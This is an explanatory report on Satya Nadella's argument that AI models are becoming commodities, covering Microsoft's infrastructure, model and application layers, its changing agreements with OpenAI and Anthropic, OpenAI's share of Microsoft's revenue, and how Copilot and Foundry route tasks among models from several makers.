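# Satya Nadella and Microsoft on AI models as commodities and the use of many models

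## What does Microsoft sell in AI, and how dependent is it on OpenAI?

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive since 2014, believes no single AI model will take the whole market. He expects buyers to have several capable models to choose from, some of them free to download, and much of the profit to go to the companies that own the computing infrastructure, business data and software around the models. He is predicting commoditization, in which rival products become interchangeable to buyers, so competition pushes prices towards cost. In a winner-take-all market, one supplier would instead get nearly all the business. Nadella grants that this could happen if one model were far better than the rest, or if a model that everybody used kept learning from its work after release (continual learning), but he does not expect it.

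Microsoft stands to gain if Nadella is right that AI models are becoming commodities. It sells the things he expects to keep their value, and since 2019 it has relied on OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, for its best models.

### Three layers

Nadella described Microsoft's AI business in *Satya Nadella — How Microsoft is preparing for AGI*, a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Dylan Patel, the founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work a person can.) He divided the business into infrastructure, models and applications, and said that Microsoft should compete in each on its merits and should not assume that one company will own all three.

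Microsoft's most basic AI business is renting out computers through Azure, its cloud service. Companies that do this worldwide, such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, are called hyperscalers. AI customers use the machines for training, which sets a model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine what it does), and for inference, which runs the finished model to answer requests. A lab such as OpenAI rents chips in bulk with little software on top, which Nadella calls bare metal. An ordinary company building an AI application also needs a database, storage, conventional processors and access controls. Nadella expects a lot of Microsoft's margin to come from those extras, so he prefers many medium-sized customers to a few enormous ones.

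The next layer is the models. A frontier model is one of the most capable general models available at a given time. Microsoft sells access to frontier models through Foundry, an Azure service where customers build applications with models from many makers. Foundry also carries open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Nadella usually calls these models "open source". Microsoft also builds some models of its own, under the name MAI, and collects a percentage of OpenAI's revenue.

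The top layer is applications. Copilot is Microsoft's family of AI assistants, mainly Microsoft 365 Copilot for office work and GitHub Copilot for programming, and customers mostly pay for it by subscription. Microsoft adds scaffolding, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, data and permissions (in 2026 Microsoft began calling it the "harness"). Nadella's example was an agent for Excel. Microsoft put one of OpenAI's GPT models into the middle tier of Office and taught it to use Excel's own tools, so it can detect and fix a wrong formula instead of relying only on the pixels on the screen. GitHub Copilot also has a setting for model routing, which automatically sends each task to one of several models based on quality, speed and cost.

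A firm that subscribes to Microsoft 365 Copilot may be paying at once for an application, the OpenAI model it calls and the Azure machines that run the model. This makes AI revenue hard to isolate, and Microsoft does not report it separately. Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026), the annual report for the fiscal year that ended on 30 June 2026, puts Azure and GitHub in one segment, Microsoft 365 Copilot in another and the consumer Copilot in a third. Revenue from Azure and other cloud services grew 41% that year. Microsoft 365's commercial cloud revenue grew 17%, which Microsoft attributed partly to Copilot.

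### The partnership up to October 2025

Microsoft put $1 billion into OpenAI in 2019. By 2023 its Azure service was also OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. The companies dropped the exclusivity clause in January 2025 but kept many others, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026). Microsoft still had a right of first refusal on OpenAI's new computing business. Its funding commitments to OpenAI had grown to $13 billion, of which it had paid $11.7 billion by the end of 2025, according to Game Industry Library's summary of Microsoft's quarterly filing (2026).

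On 28 October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI announced a new agreement as OpenAI's commercial arm became a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose). Microsoft (2025) put its stake at roughly 27%, worth about $135 billion, which implies that OpenAI is worth about $500 billion. Without OpenAI's recent funding rounds, its stake would have been 32.5%.

The licence mattered at least as much as the shares. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products now ran through 2032 and covered models built after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until 2030 or until an independent panel of experts confirmed that OpenAI had reached AGI, whichever came first. The deal excluded OpenAI's consumer hardware but covered almost everything else, and Nadella said in the Patel interview that Microsoft could use all of OpenAI's work on designing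 its own chips.

OpenAI contracted to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply any computing OpenAI needed beyond that. The agreement also freed Microsoft to pursue AGI alone or with other partners, a freedom it needed for its MAI models to become significant.

Microsoft kept some exclusivity over OpenAI's API, though the terms confused even Nadella's interviewers. An API, or application programming interface, lets other companies' software send requests to a model and get answers back. Nadella divided OpenAI into two businesses. OpenAI could run ChatGPT, its finished software for users, on any cloud, but it had to run the API, a platform for other builders, on Azure. He had earlier described the exclusive part as the "stateless" calls, meaning requests after which the server remembers nothing. Dwarkesh Patel asked what would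 happen to that exclusivity once AI agents needed memory and stored sessions. Dylan Patel asked about a hypothetical case in which Salesforce, the business-software company, trained a model with OpenAI and wanted to deploy it on Amazon's cloud. Nadella replied that they would have to come to Azure for any custom arrangement of that kind, with a few exceptions such as the US government.

The terms Microsoft had published were somewhat looser than this answer. API products, including those OpenAI developed with partners, had to run on Azure, while other products could run anywhere. Much therefore depended on what counted as an API product, which would have become harder to determine as AI companies sold more whole agents instead of single answers.

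### The end of exclusivity in April 2026

The arrangement lasted six months. On 27 April 2026, Microsoft (2026) and OpenAI (2026) announced an amendment that lets OpenAI sell all its products, including the API, through any cloud provider. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive.

Microsoft remains OpenAI's primary cloud partner and a major shareholder. OpenAI's products launch first on Azure unless Microsoft cannot support the capabilities they need and chooses not to. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its revenue, but OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft the same percentage as before through 2030, up to a total cap.

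Under the October agreement, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft had no fixed end date and would have continued until the expert panel confirmed AGI, so a technical success at OpenAI could have ended them early. The April version makes the payments independent of OpenAI's technical progress, but it also caps them and sets a fixed end date.

It is less clear how much Microsoft lost by giving up exclusivity. Foley (2026) pointed out in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* that OpenAI already had deals with Amazon's and Google's clouds, so the amendment partly formalized a move already under way. The amendment is consistent with Nadella's theory. If models are turning into commodities, sole rights to one family of them are worth little, and it makes sense to trade those rights for lower costs and steadier income. But a company that had simply lost the bargaining power to hold OpenAI to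 exclusivity would probably have signed something similar. Nadella said of the October terms that OpenAI needed flexibility to find computing and Microsoft accommodated it, which fits either explanation.

### The capacity Microsoft chose not to build

OpenAI needed to look elsewhere partly because Microsoft paused its data-center expansion in the second half of 2024. According to Dylan Patel, Microsoft had been on course to pass Amazon as the largest provider of infrastructure by 2028 at the latest. During the pause, it gave up data-center sites that it had planned to lease, and Google, Meta, Oracle and in some cases Amazon took them. Patel's firm had forecast that Microsoft's data centers would draw 12 to 13 gigawatts of electric power by 2028. After the pause, his forecast was about nine and a half gigawatts, roughly a quarter less.

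Nadella gave several reasons, some better than others. The one he put most bluntly was that Microsoft did not want to be "a hoster for one company", with a massive book of business from a single buyer. In that case, he argued, the host and the buyer ought to be one company. He also expected any AI firm that grew large enough to run its own machines eventually, which would leave its former host with empty data centers.

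His point about chips is more technical and, on the whole, stronger. Nvidia, which makes most AI processors, was releasing new generations faster than before. The racks of its coming Vera Rubin generation draw much more power than the GB200 and GB300 systems of 2025 and need very different cooling, so a hall built for one suits the other badly. Filling several gigawatts at once would have left Microsoft with four or five years of depreciation on a single generation. Nadella preferred to build some capacity every year, and said that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had advised him to get each new generation into service as quickly as possible. He said that in Atlanta, Microsoft handed the equipment over to a real workload about 90 days after receiving it.

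Location mattered too. Training can happen almost anywhere with cheap power, but inference has to happen where the law and the customer allow. Microsoft has promised European clients that it will keep their data within the European Union, so it cannot send their requests to Texas, even when a delay would be acceptable. Nadella wanted some of the capacity in Europe, India and the United Arab Emirates.

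Nadella's approach to data centers assumes that Microsoft will serve many models. He said that a data center optimized for one model architecture is "one tweak away" from losing its purpose. He had in mind changes like the mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of a model for any given request and could make the existing wiring between chips unsuitable. He therefore insists on what he calls a fungible fleet, machines that can do training one month and inference the next, for whichever model is in demand. This depends largely on software that lets Microsoft evict one job and schedule another without leaving chips idle. Nadella claimed that for a given family of GPT models, software alone had raised the output per dollar and per watt by five or ten times, and in some cases perhaps by forty.

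Dylan Patel was not persuaded. He forecast that Oracle would grow from a fifth of Microsoft's size in this business to larger than Microsoft by the end of 2027, largely by taking work that Microsoft had turned down. Oracle's gross margin would be around 35%, which is still a profit, though well below the 66% that Microsoft reported for its whole cloud business in fiscal 2026 (a figure that includes Office subscriptions). In Patel's view, Microsoft had created a new hyperscaler by refusing the work. He also asked why Microsoft could not have built the missing three and a half gigawatts and kept them for Azure, Office and GitHub Copilot.

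Nadella answered that he had to think about the next 50 years, not the next five, and that he would rather spread such an amount over 2027 and 2028. His case looks weakest here, because Microsoft probably underestimated demand, whatever the merits of its long-term plan. Soon after giving up sites, it was renting capacity from competitors. In the weeks before the interview it had signed deals with Iris Energy, Nebius and Lambda, smaller firms that specialize in AI chips, and Nadella acknowledged that it was also buying from Oracle. Construction has since caught up. Microsoft's property and equipment, after depreciation, rose from $205 billion to $313 billion in fiscal 2026, and it has signed a further $329 billion of leases, mainly for data centers, that have not yet begun.

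Dwarkesh Patel raised a different worry. Nadella's plan assumes that a long tail of businesses will come to Azure for their AI, but they might deal directly with OpenAI or Anthropic instead, making the labs the platform. Bare metal for the labs may then be the main thing left to sell, and Microsoft would have turned down the growing part of the market. Nadella replied that a real application always needs databases and storage next to the model, and that customers would find all the models on Azure anyway. The second point has been weaker since April 2026, because OpenAI can now offer its API on Amazon's and Google's clouds too.

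### How much of the revenue comes from OpenAI

Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in fiscal 2026, according to its annual filing, as reported in *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026). This includes both OpenAI's revenue-share payments and what it pays to rent computing. It was 7.3% of Microsoft's total revenue of $331.8 billion, and more than its revenue from LinkedIn ($19.8 billion) or Xbox ($21.8 billion).

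OpenAI's share of Microsoft's revenue is rising quickly. According to *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026), OpenAI brought in $10 billion in the quarter to 30 September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's $92.3 billion revenue. That was two thirds more than the fiscal 2026 quarterly average of about $6 billion, while Microsoft's total revenue was only about 11% above its own average. In its annual report, Microsoft could still state that no single customer accounted for more than 10% of its sales. It will not be able to repeat that for fiscal 2027 if OpenAI's share holds for the rest of the year.

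Corden (2026), in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, reported a much higher figure from an analysis of the same filings, which put OpenAI at about 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue. The two figures are consistent because the 70% leaves out Windows, LinkedIn, ordinary cloud storage and everything else that is not AI. Microsoft does not report AI revenue as a separate line, so the analyst has to estimate the total. The nearest official figure is Nadella's statement that the AI business was running at $37 billion a year at the end of March 2026. Microsoft did not update that number with its July results, as the Chinese news site 界面 (Jiemian) noted in *微软最新披露显示其AI业务收入主要来自OpenAI* (2026).

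Dividing $24.1 billion by $37 billion gives 65%. But the $37 billion is an annual pace, which projects recent sales over twelve months, so in a fast-growing business it tends to exceed the past year's revenue. A 70% share would imply AI revenue of about $34 billion for fiscal 2026, which is plausible. It is also unclear whether Nadella's $37 billion includes the revenue-share payments as the $24.1 billion does.

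| Revenue from OpenAI | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|
| $24.1 billion, fiscal 2026 | All Microsoft revenue, $331.8 billion | 7.3% |
| $10 billion, July to September 2026 | All Microsoft revenue, $92.3 billion | about 11% |
| $24.1 billion, fiscal 2026 | Annual pace of AI revenue in March 2026, $37 billion | 65% |
| $24.1 billion, fiscal 2026 | AI revenue for the year, about $34 billion (implied by the estimate) | about 70% |

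Microsoft could therefore lose OpenAI as a customer and remain a very large and profitable company, but its AI business would shrink to perhaps a third of its size. That dependence fits poorly with Nadella's remark about not wanting to host one company. The pause kept OpenAI from taking up the whole data-center programme, but it had not given Microsoft a diversified AI business by mid-2026.

There is also some doubt about the quality of the revenue. Newsquawk's *Microsoft (MSFT) says AI sales mostly come from OpenAI, according to disclosures* raises the problem of circularity, because Microsoft owns part of its largest AI customer and has given it money, some of which comes back as sales. This probably explains only a small part of the revenue, since Microsoft had paid OpenAI a total of $11.7 billion by the end of 2025 and took in twice that from it in fiscal 2026 alone. Most of the cash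 must have come from OpenAI's own customers and its other investors. The more ordinary risk is that OpenAI will be unable to pay its bills. According to Prior, it owed Microsoft $6.0 billion on 30 June 2026, or about three months of sales at that year's rate.

Profit is harder to judge than revenue because Microsoft does not disclose its margin on these sales. The revenue-share payments cost Microsoft almost nothing to earn, while renting out machines requires spending on chips, buildings and power, so profit depends heavily on the split between the two. In June 2026, Microsoft had $678 billion of commercial revenue under contract that it had not yet recorded, 84% more than a year before. OpenAI's $250 billion order of October 2025 would equal 37% of that if OpenAI had used none of it by then.

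Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI is technical as well as financial, because its products run on OpenAI's technology. In the annual report, Microsoft told investors that it did not believe its research and product development were materially dependent on any single licence. Eight months earlier, Nadella had told his interviewers that Microsoft would use OpenAI's models "to the maximum" across all its products for the next seven years. The two statements are hard to reconcile for 2025, but less so for 2026, with Anthropic's models in Copilot and the MAI models improving. The licence to OpenAI's models ends in 2032, however, and by then Microsoft will need frontier models of its own or an agreement with a company that has them.

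## Why does Nadella think no single AI model will win the market?

The end of Microsoft's OpenAI licence in 2032 will matter much less if several other companies are selling models of similar quality by then, and Nadella expects they will be. But people often run his view together with two stronger ones, and he has moved between the three himself:

- No one model takes the whole market.
- Models become interchangeable to buyers.
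- Most of the profit goes to other layers, such as computing, data and applications.

A market can have several suppliers and still earn them good margins. Cloud computing does, partly because customers find it hard to switch providers. Javaid Sofi, in a critique of Nadella for the competition-policy site ProMarket, puts Amazon's share of the cloud at about 28%, Microsoft's at 21% and Google's at 14%. A two-year British competition inquiry concluded that technical barriers, charges for taking data out and software licensing lock customers in to their existing provider. Three or four rich AI labs could divide the model market in much the same way.

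Interchangeable models would not guarantee Microsoft a profit either. If cloud providers and application makers competed just as hard, customers would get the savings. Sofi's historical comparison is MS-DOS, the operating system that Microsoft licensed to every PC maker that wanted it. The PC makers drove each other's prices down, and Microsoft kept the profit only because its own product had not become interchangeable too.

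### February 2025: more than one winner

In *Satya Nadella — Microsoft’s AGI plan & quantum breakthrough*, Dwarkesh Patel asked where AI would create value. Nadella was confident about the hyperscalers, because AI needs so much computing and each agent can start programs that start others. He called the picture beyond that "a little fuzzy". He did not expect a single model to win, and gave several reasons, some stronger than others.

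Nadella argued mainly from the behaviour of corporate buyers. When Microsoft was starting Azure, investors told him that Amazon had already won, but he had learned from competing against Oracle and IBM in server software that companies insist on having more than one supplier. He made an exception for consumer markets, where he thought ChatGPT had already turned an early lead into a lasting one. The history of the cloud supports his argument about corporate buyers, but Windows shows that their wish for a second supplier only matters if that supplier can meet their needs. Companies put Windows on most of their office PCs for decades, whatever they thought about depending on one supplier, because the programs they needed ran on it.

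Nadella also expected open-source models to constrain closed ones, as open-source operating systems had constrained Windows. This is plausible, though Linux did far better on servers than on desktops, so how much they constrain closed models depends on how good the free alternative is for a given task. He added that if AI is as powerful as people claim, states will not let private companies take over the world. That may well be true, but a government could also choose a national champion and protect it.

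Nadella's last reason was that models will always depend on a large cloud because they need more than AI chips. This explains why cloud companies get paid, but it has little to do with how many models there will be. One dominant lab could rent from all three big clouds or build its own data centers, which Nadella expects the largest labs to do eventually.

Dwarkesh Patel brought up commoditization, noting that people could once have dismissed the cloud as a chip in a box and been wrong about its margins. Nadella agreed that "at scale, nothing is commodity," because running a cloud across more than 60 regions takes know-how that rivals find hard to duplicate. He said his point had been about whether there would be one winner, and that he likes big markets with room for a couple of winners, as long as Microsoft is one of them.

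So in February 2025 Nadella was defending only the claim that the market would have several suppliers. His answer counts against the claim that models become interchangeable, since training a frontier model also takes know-how that is hard to duplicate. But later in the same interview he called AI an abundant "commodity", apparently meaning a cheap input that everyone uses. He said the big winners would be the industries that used it, not the technology companies.

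### November 2025: software that picks the model

Nine months later he went further. Dwarkesh Patel described a future in which an AI does days of work on its own and its maker charges thousands of dollars for access, as if the AI were a colleague. Patel asked why the model's maker would not take all the margin, when the scaffolding around the model mattered less and less.

Nadella's reply started from the model routing in GitHub Copilot. His reasoning has several steps:

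1. The customer subscribes to Copilot and asks for a piece of work to be done, without choosing a model.
2. The software compares the available models on quality and price, and may use several of them in one job.
3. A model maker that raises its price loses the work to a rival, and the customer may never notice. At this point, Nadella said, "the commodity there will be models".
4. Meanwhile the owner of the scaffolding accumulates data on what customers ask for and which answers succeed.
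5. It takes an open-weight checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's parameters), trains it further on that data and moves most of the tasks to it.

By the last step, the application company has become a model company, and it pays the frontier labs only for tasks its own model cannot do. Nadella thought there would always be a fairly capable open-weight model to start from.

The weak point in this argument is the assumption that models are comparable. A router can only make suppliers compete on tasks that at least two of them do well. If only one model can complete a difficult migration of old software, the router will choose it every time, at almost any price. Routing can't make models interchangeable, so the market could split, with low margins on routine work and high margins on the hardest tasks.

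Nadella then said that model companies may suffer a "winner's curse", because they do the difficult and expensive innovation and are then "one copy away" from seeing it commoditized. Economists use the term differently, to describe how the winner of an auction tends to overpay when the object is worth the same to all bidders but each can only estimate its value. Suppose an oil field is worth $100 million and three companies estimate it at $80 million, $95 million and $125 million. Their estimates are right on average, but if each bids its estimate, the most optimistic company wins and overpays by $25 million. Bidders can protect themselves by bidding below their estimates.

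In Nadella's version, a lab can lose money even if it knows exactly what its model is worth, because others get the benefit without paying for the research. Economists would normally call this a spillover. A rival might release an open-weight model of the same quality, or train one on the first model's answers, which is known as distillation. Whether this ruins the lab depends on how long its model stays ahead. The model may repay its cost many times over if it leads for two years, but probably not if it leads for only six weeks.

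Nadella was more tentative on this point than some summaries suggest. "I think the argument can be made both ways," he concluded, adding that time would tell whether the value moved to the model or was divided between model and scaffolding. He also granted that events had probably debunked the old idea that a company could succeed by wrapping software around someone else's model. When Dylan Patel objected that model makers' margins had widened during 2025 despite competition, Nadella answered that, as a builder of tools, he would replace any model whose maker charged too much. He said that with several good models and open source as a check, there was "enough room" to build value on top, which is a much more modest claim than saying that models will be commodities.

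### How he could turn out to be wrong

Nadella acknowledged that he would be wrong if one model were ahead of the rest by a "massive distance", or if one model were used everywhere and never stopped learning. Of the second situation he said, "that's game set match and you shut shop". His interviewers' objections mostly try to show that one of these situations is likely.

In February 2025 Dwarkesh Patel suggested that a lab could entrench its lead by using its AI to build better AI, perhaps eventually with an automated researcher. Nadella responded that running a cloud is difficult and that every model needs computing power. Neither point answers Patel's argument, because a lab whose models were improving themselves would still need data centers but could presumably rent them easily.

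Nadella could have given a better reply using a rule of thumb he had repeated earlier in the conversation, that intelligence is the logarithm of computing power. On that rule, a lab with computing power *C* trails a rival with 2*C* by log 2*C* − log *C* = log 2, however large the two labs become, so outspending a competitor does not produce a runaway lead. But the self-improvement objection is about discovering better methods, which act like additional computing power. If the better model also discovers them faster, the gap can widen every year, unless the methods leak. Nadella did not answer this objection, since he addressed neither the speed of discovery nor the leaks.

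In November, Dwarkesh Patel raised an objection based on continual learning. People learn on the job but cannot merge what they have learned, whereas copies of a model could. A model deployed across the economy might therefore learn every job at once and feed all of it back into the next version. Patel argued that no other model could then replace it, because only that model could do all the work.

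Nadella conceded that this would end the contest, but said it did not describe the world he saw. In coding, for example, several models were in wide use, and dominance by any one was becoming less likely every day. He compared models to databases, where different types have survived for different purposes. He expected learning to produce some network effects, but not in every field, country and market segment at once.

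The variety of models in 2025 is weak evidence that no single model will win. Those models mostly did not learn from their work after release, so their coexistence doesn't show what would happen once models did. A story Nadella told in February supports the same objection to his view. He recalled that in the 1990s everyone at Microsoft assumed the web was all about being distributed, so they failed to see that search would become its biggest business. The web was varied at the time, but Google still won search.

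Nadella's point about countries and segments is stronger, because it rests on causes that could last. Laws may keep a hospital's records in its own country, and a bank may refuse to let a supplier learn from its trades. His comparison with databases is much less convincing. Different databases survive because each involves a different technical compromise, but the objection is about a system that can learn any job.

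Dwarkesh Patel's other challenge was that a model able to use a computer as well as an office worker would not need the special access Microsoft had given its Excel agent. It could open the formulas itself, or move the data from Office into another program.

Nadella answered that agents would still use purpose-built tools, because doing so takes fewer tokens (the units of text that models process and suppliers charge for) than working through a screen. An autonomous agent would also need a computer, an identity, storage, security and a record of its actions. Microsoft already sells these for human employees, and could charge per agent as well as per user. He said companies building agents for office work were already asking for Windows 365, which provides a PC in the cloud.

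This is a reasonable forecast of demand, though it changes the subject from applications to infrastructure. An agent that can move a company's files out of Excel could probably also move them out of Microsoft's storage. When Dylan Patel pressed him on migration, Nadella said he expected people and agents to work together for a long time, but admitted that this did not fully answer the question. Agents might one day work only with other agents, using software that a model company generated on the spot. In that case, he said, Microsoft would be one of those model companies.

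Computer use weakens the argument that the profit will go to whoever provides the scaffolding, but it does not imply that one model will win. If three models can all use a computer like a person, customers should be able to switch between them more easily, because none of them depends on special connections to the customer's software.

### 2026: each firm should own its learning

In 2026 Nadella moved from predicting the market to advising companies. At the World Economic Forum in January, he told Larry Fink, head of the investment company BlackRock, that a firm needs to put its unwritten knowledge into the weights (parameters) of a model that it controls. Gray's *The Erosion of Corporate Sovereignty* quotes him as saying that otherwise the firm has "no sovereignty" and leaks value to "some model company somewhere". According to heise online's *Microsoft CEO Nadella*, he also called the location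 of the data center the least important factor, a view that suits Microsoft's interests as an American cloud company with European customers.

Nadella explains his view most fully in an essay on his website, "A frontier without an ecosystem is not stable". Miami Herald's *Microsoft's CEO sends the AI industry a strong warning* reports that he posted it on X on 14 June. He writes that a company will have human capital and "token capital", meaning AI capabilities that it owns and controls. The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella warns of a small number of AI systems* quotes his main recommendation, to worry less about picking the best model and to build "a learning loop on top of models". The model then becomes an input that the firm can buy from whoever offers the best terms.

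He had explained the mechanics two weeks earlier at Build, Microsoft's developer conference. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies*, he told the analyst Ben Thompson that he had first thought of models as stateless APIs and then as something like databases, but that "they're really more than that". So he had dropped the comparison he relied on in November. He now wanted every company to have a "hill-climbing machine", a system that keeps improving against a goal the company sets.

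Such a system starts with private evals, which are tests of the company's own work that outsiders never see. The company then builds a practice environment, where a model attempts tasks and is scored, and keeps traces, which are records of how people and agents did the work. Different models compete on the tests. In Latent Space's *Satya Nadella* (2026), Nadella said the "acid test" of a company's control is whether it can replace model A with model B and continue to improve.

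Microsoft's example at Build was an agent for Land O'Lakes, the American dairy and farming cooperative. The agent first ran on one of OpenAI's large GPT models, and Microsoft used the traces to train a model with only 5 billion parameters. Nadella told Thompson that the small model delivered the same outcome, and told Latent Space that it did better. Either result supports step five of his November argument, at least for one task Microsoft chose to demonstrate. But the large model had to do the work first, so its maker still gets paid when customers have new tasks.

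Private learning is also a better reply to the continual-learning objection than the variety of existing models. No model can learn every job if companies keep the records of those jobs to themselves. Nadella now seems to take the danger more seriously. He told Latent Space that a model may need only a few samples to learn what is novel about a company's work, so companies have to protect their traces. But a shared model trained on a thousand firms' experience might be better than anything one firm could train alone. Each firm would then be tempted to use it and give up its own data in return.

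Nadella now seems less confident that the market will prevent a single winner. In 2025 he predicted that buyers would not tolerate one. In a June 2026 essay he urged them not to create one, and warned that the "political economy" would not accept a future in which a few models took all the value. Battelle (2026), in *Will AI Ever Become a True Platform?*, reads the essay as a sign that Nadella worries OpenAI and Anthropic will take everyone's business, including Microsoft's. That reading fits the text, although Microsoft sells the alternative and so has commercial reasons to sound worried. In a Wall Street Journal interview a week later, covered in IANS's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella warns against AI concentration* (2026), Nadella again said he wanted companies to use a range of models with different abilities and prices.

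Nadella's advice in January is in some tension with his test in June, because knowledge that a firm has trained into one model's weights does not move to another model. The firm can keep its evals, traces and practice environment, but it has to pay for the training again. Nadella also confirmed to Thompson that the deepest customization was possible only with Microsoft's own MAI models, so the customers who follow his advice most fully would have the most to redo if they left.

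Thompson also doubted that a company could change models so easily, because the best products seemed to come from building the model and harness together. Nadella insisted that Microsoft's harness works with models from several makers. He told Latent Space that MDASH, a Microsoft security system built this way, had found software vulnerabilities that Anthropic's Mythos model had missed. That is a counterexample, but finding vulnerabilities suits a mix of models unusually well because one model can catch what another misses.

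Sofi accepts most of Nadella's advice but thinks it should also address dependence on the cloud provider. A firm that builds its learning loop on Azure may be able to change models but not leave Azure, because its data, tools and agents all depend on Microsoft's services. Sofi would therefore apply a harder version of the acid test, in which the firm has to move the whole system to another cloud.

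## How do Microsoft's products use models from several makers?

Nadella's acid test is whether a company can replace one model with another and keep improving. Microsoft has been trying this on its own products since September 2025, when it added Anthropic's models to Microsoft 365 Copilot alongside OpenAI's.

### How Anthropic got into Copilot

Copilot began offering models from several makers on 24 September 2025, when Microsoft added two of Anthropic's Claude models to two parts of the product (Microsoft, 2025). Customers could choose Claude Opus 4.1 in Researcher, an agent that writes long reports from the web and a company's emails, files and meetings. In Copilot Studio, where companies build their own agents, they could choose Opus 4.1 or the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, and combine models from different makers in one system. OpenAI's models continued to run the rest of Copilot.

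A company's administrator had to switch Claude on, because it ran outside Microsoft's managed environments and under Anthropic's terms of service. Foley (2025) reports in *Microsoft Begins Rolling Out More Model and Agent Options for M365 Copilot* that Claude ran on Amazon's cloud. Microsoft's office software was therefore sending some customers' work to Microsoft's largest cloud competitor.

Microsoft presented the change as a matter of choice. *How Microsoft's New Office Chief Fixed Copilot and Won Over Nadella*, an October 2026 article in The Information summarized by Parekh (2026) in *AI*, attributes it to problems with Copilot. By mid-2025, customers were unhappy with Copilot's bugs and its poor handling of Excel and PowerPoint tasks. Charles Lamanna, then a Microsoft president and now head of Office and Copilot, proposed paying Anthropic for better models. "At the time, that was heresy,"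 he recalled. Microsoft could already use OpenAI's models at no extra cost, and its commercial chief, Judson Althoff, objected to the price. Lamanna won Nadella over with demonstrations in which Anthropic's models did the math in Excel better and made better-looking slides.

Microsoft could use OpenAI's models for free and still chose to pay for Anthropic's, which counts against the idea that models are interchangeable. The difference between them must have been worth paying for. But according to Parekh, OpenAI's models caught up during 2026, and Lamanna had Copilot's agent mode use them more because Microsoft doesn't pay for them. Even so, Microsoft was on track in October to pay Anthropic more than $2 billion a year.

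### The November 2025 deal

On 18 November 2025, Microsoft and Anthropic (2025) announced a three-way deal with Nvidia. Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of Azure computing capacity and to contract for up to one gigawatt of additional capacity. Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia up to $10 billion. Anthropic and Nvidia would also work together to optimize Claude for Nvidia's chips and future Nvidia chips for Claude.

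Microsoft gave Foundry customers access to Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1 and Haiku 4.5, which made Claude the only frontier model on all three of the biggest clouds. OpenAI could not sell its API as widely until April 2026. Microsoft also promised to keep Claude in GitHub Copilot, Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Studio.

In the quarter to 30 June 2026, Microsoft (2026) recorded a paper gain of $3.2 billion on its Anthropic stake, or 64% of the maximum it had agreed to invest. The stake is also a hedge in case Nadella is wrong that models will become commodities. Microsoft buys Claude, so it wants the model to be cheap and easy to replace, but its stake is worth more if Anthropic can charge a lot for Claude.

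### Keeping the model separate from everything else

On the July 2026 earnings call, Nadella said Microsoft keeps the harness, context, memory and "action space" (the set of actions an agent may take) separate from any one family of models. This design is supposed to make models replaceable. He said it lowers costs and protects the business if a supplier fails, "because every model is substitutable".

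Suppose an analyst asks Copilot why a budget spreadsheet doesn't add up. The harness collects context such as the spreadsheet and related emails, and adds anything relevant from memory, perhaps that this team reports in thousands of dollars. It sends all this to a model with a list of permitted actions, such as reading a formula or changing a cell. The model replies with a request for one of those actions. The harness checks that the analyst has permission, carries out the action and returns the result to the model. These steps repeat until the job is finished. Because all the records are outside the model, the harness can send the next request to a different model.

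Nadella told Stratechery that GitHub Copilot, Copilot Cowork (an agent for longer office tasks) and Microsoft's security products all use the same harness. He also said customers could take an open-weight model, tune it themselves and put it into Copilot.

A harness that accepts any model may not work equally well with all of them, since models differ in how they follow instructions and use tools. Lamanna worried that if Microsoft built Copilot for too long on "model monogamy", it would "bake in too much dependence on that model's behaviors". Some of that tuning is deliberate, as when Microsoft worked with OpenAI to optimize GPT-5.6 for office work in its apps. Microsoft also made GPT-5.6 the preferred model for Microsoft 365 Copilot. A rival model could replace it, but would presumably start at a disadvantage.

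Microsoft also uses models together. According to Parekh, a feature of Researcher called Critique has Claude check the work of OpenAI's model. Nadella said his favourite feature of GitHub Copilot was "rubber duck", which he uses to have one model check others. These features give customers a reason to keep several suppliers, as Nadella expects, but they are useful only because the models differ and make different mistakes.

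Outside developers can build in a similar way through Foundry. Its catalog had over 11,000 models by July 2026, including models from Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the French company Mistral. Levi Strauss, for example, uses OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in Foundry as it brings more than 1,000 specialized agents onto one platform.

### How the software chooses a model

In GitHub Copilot, developers can pick a model for each task or use the automatic setting, on which Nadella based his argument in November 2025. He told Stratechery that he mostly lets the software choose, and that training models to assign tasks to other models was one of the biggest pieces of work at Microsoft.

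Microsoft explains the mechanics most fully for a separate product, the router it sells through Foundry, which developers can also connect to GitHub Copilot. According to Microsoft's *Model router in Foundry Models* (2026), the router chooses among more than 40 models in two steps:

1. It removes the models that cannot serve the request, for example because they cannot read images or use a tool the request needs.
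2. It reads the request and the conversation so far, estimates how well each remaining model would answer, and picks one. The customer decides whether it should favour quality, cost or a balance of the two.

It does this for every model call, which matters for agents because one task can involve dozens of calls. Many of them are routine, such as choosing the next tool, and don't need the best model.

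The router sometimes stays with a model even when another would be slightly better or cheaper. Model providers can cache the text a model has already processed, so the model doesn't have to process a long conversation again at each step. Switching models in the middle of a job loses that saving, so the router tends to stay with the same model while its cache is likely to be available and its quality is comparable to the alternatives.

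Suppose a company has 1,000 tasks and a strong model that costs 10 cents per task, so sending everything to that model costs $100. The router instead sends the 800 tasks that look easy to a model that costs 1 cent per task and the other 200 to the strong one. A tenth of the 800 fail, and the company notices and redoes them on the strong model, which brings the total to $36.

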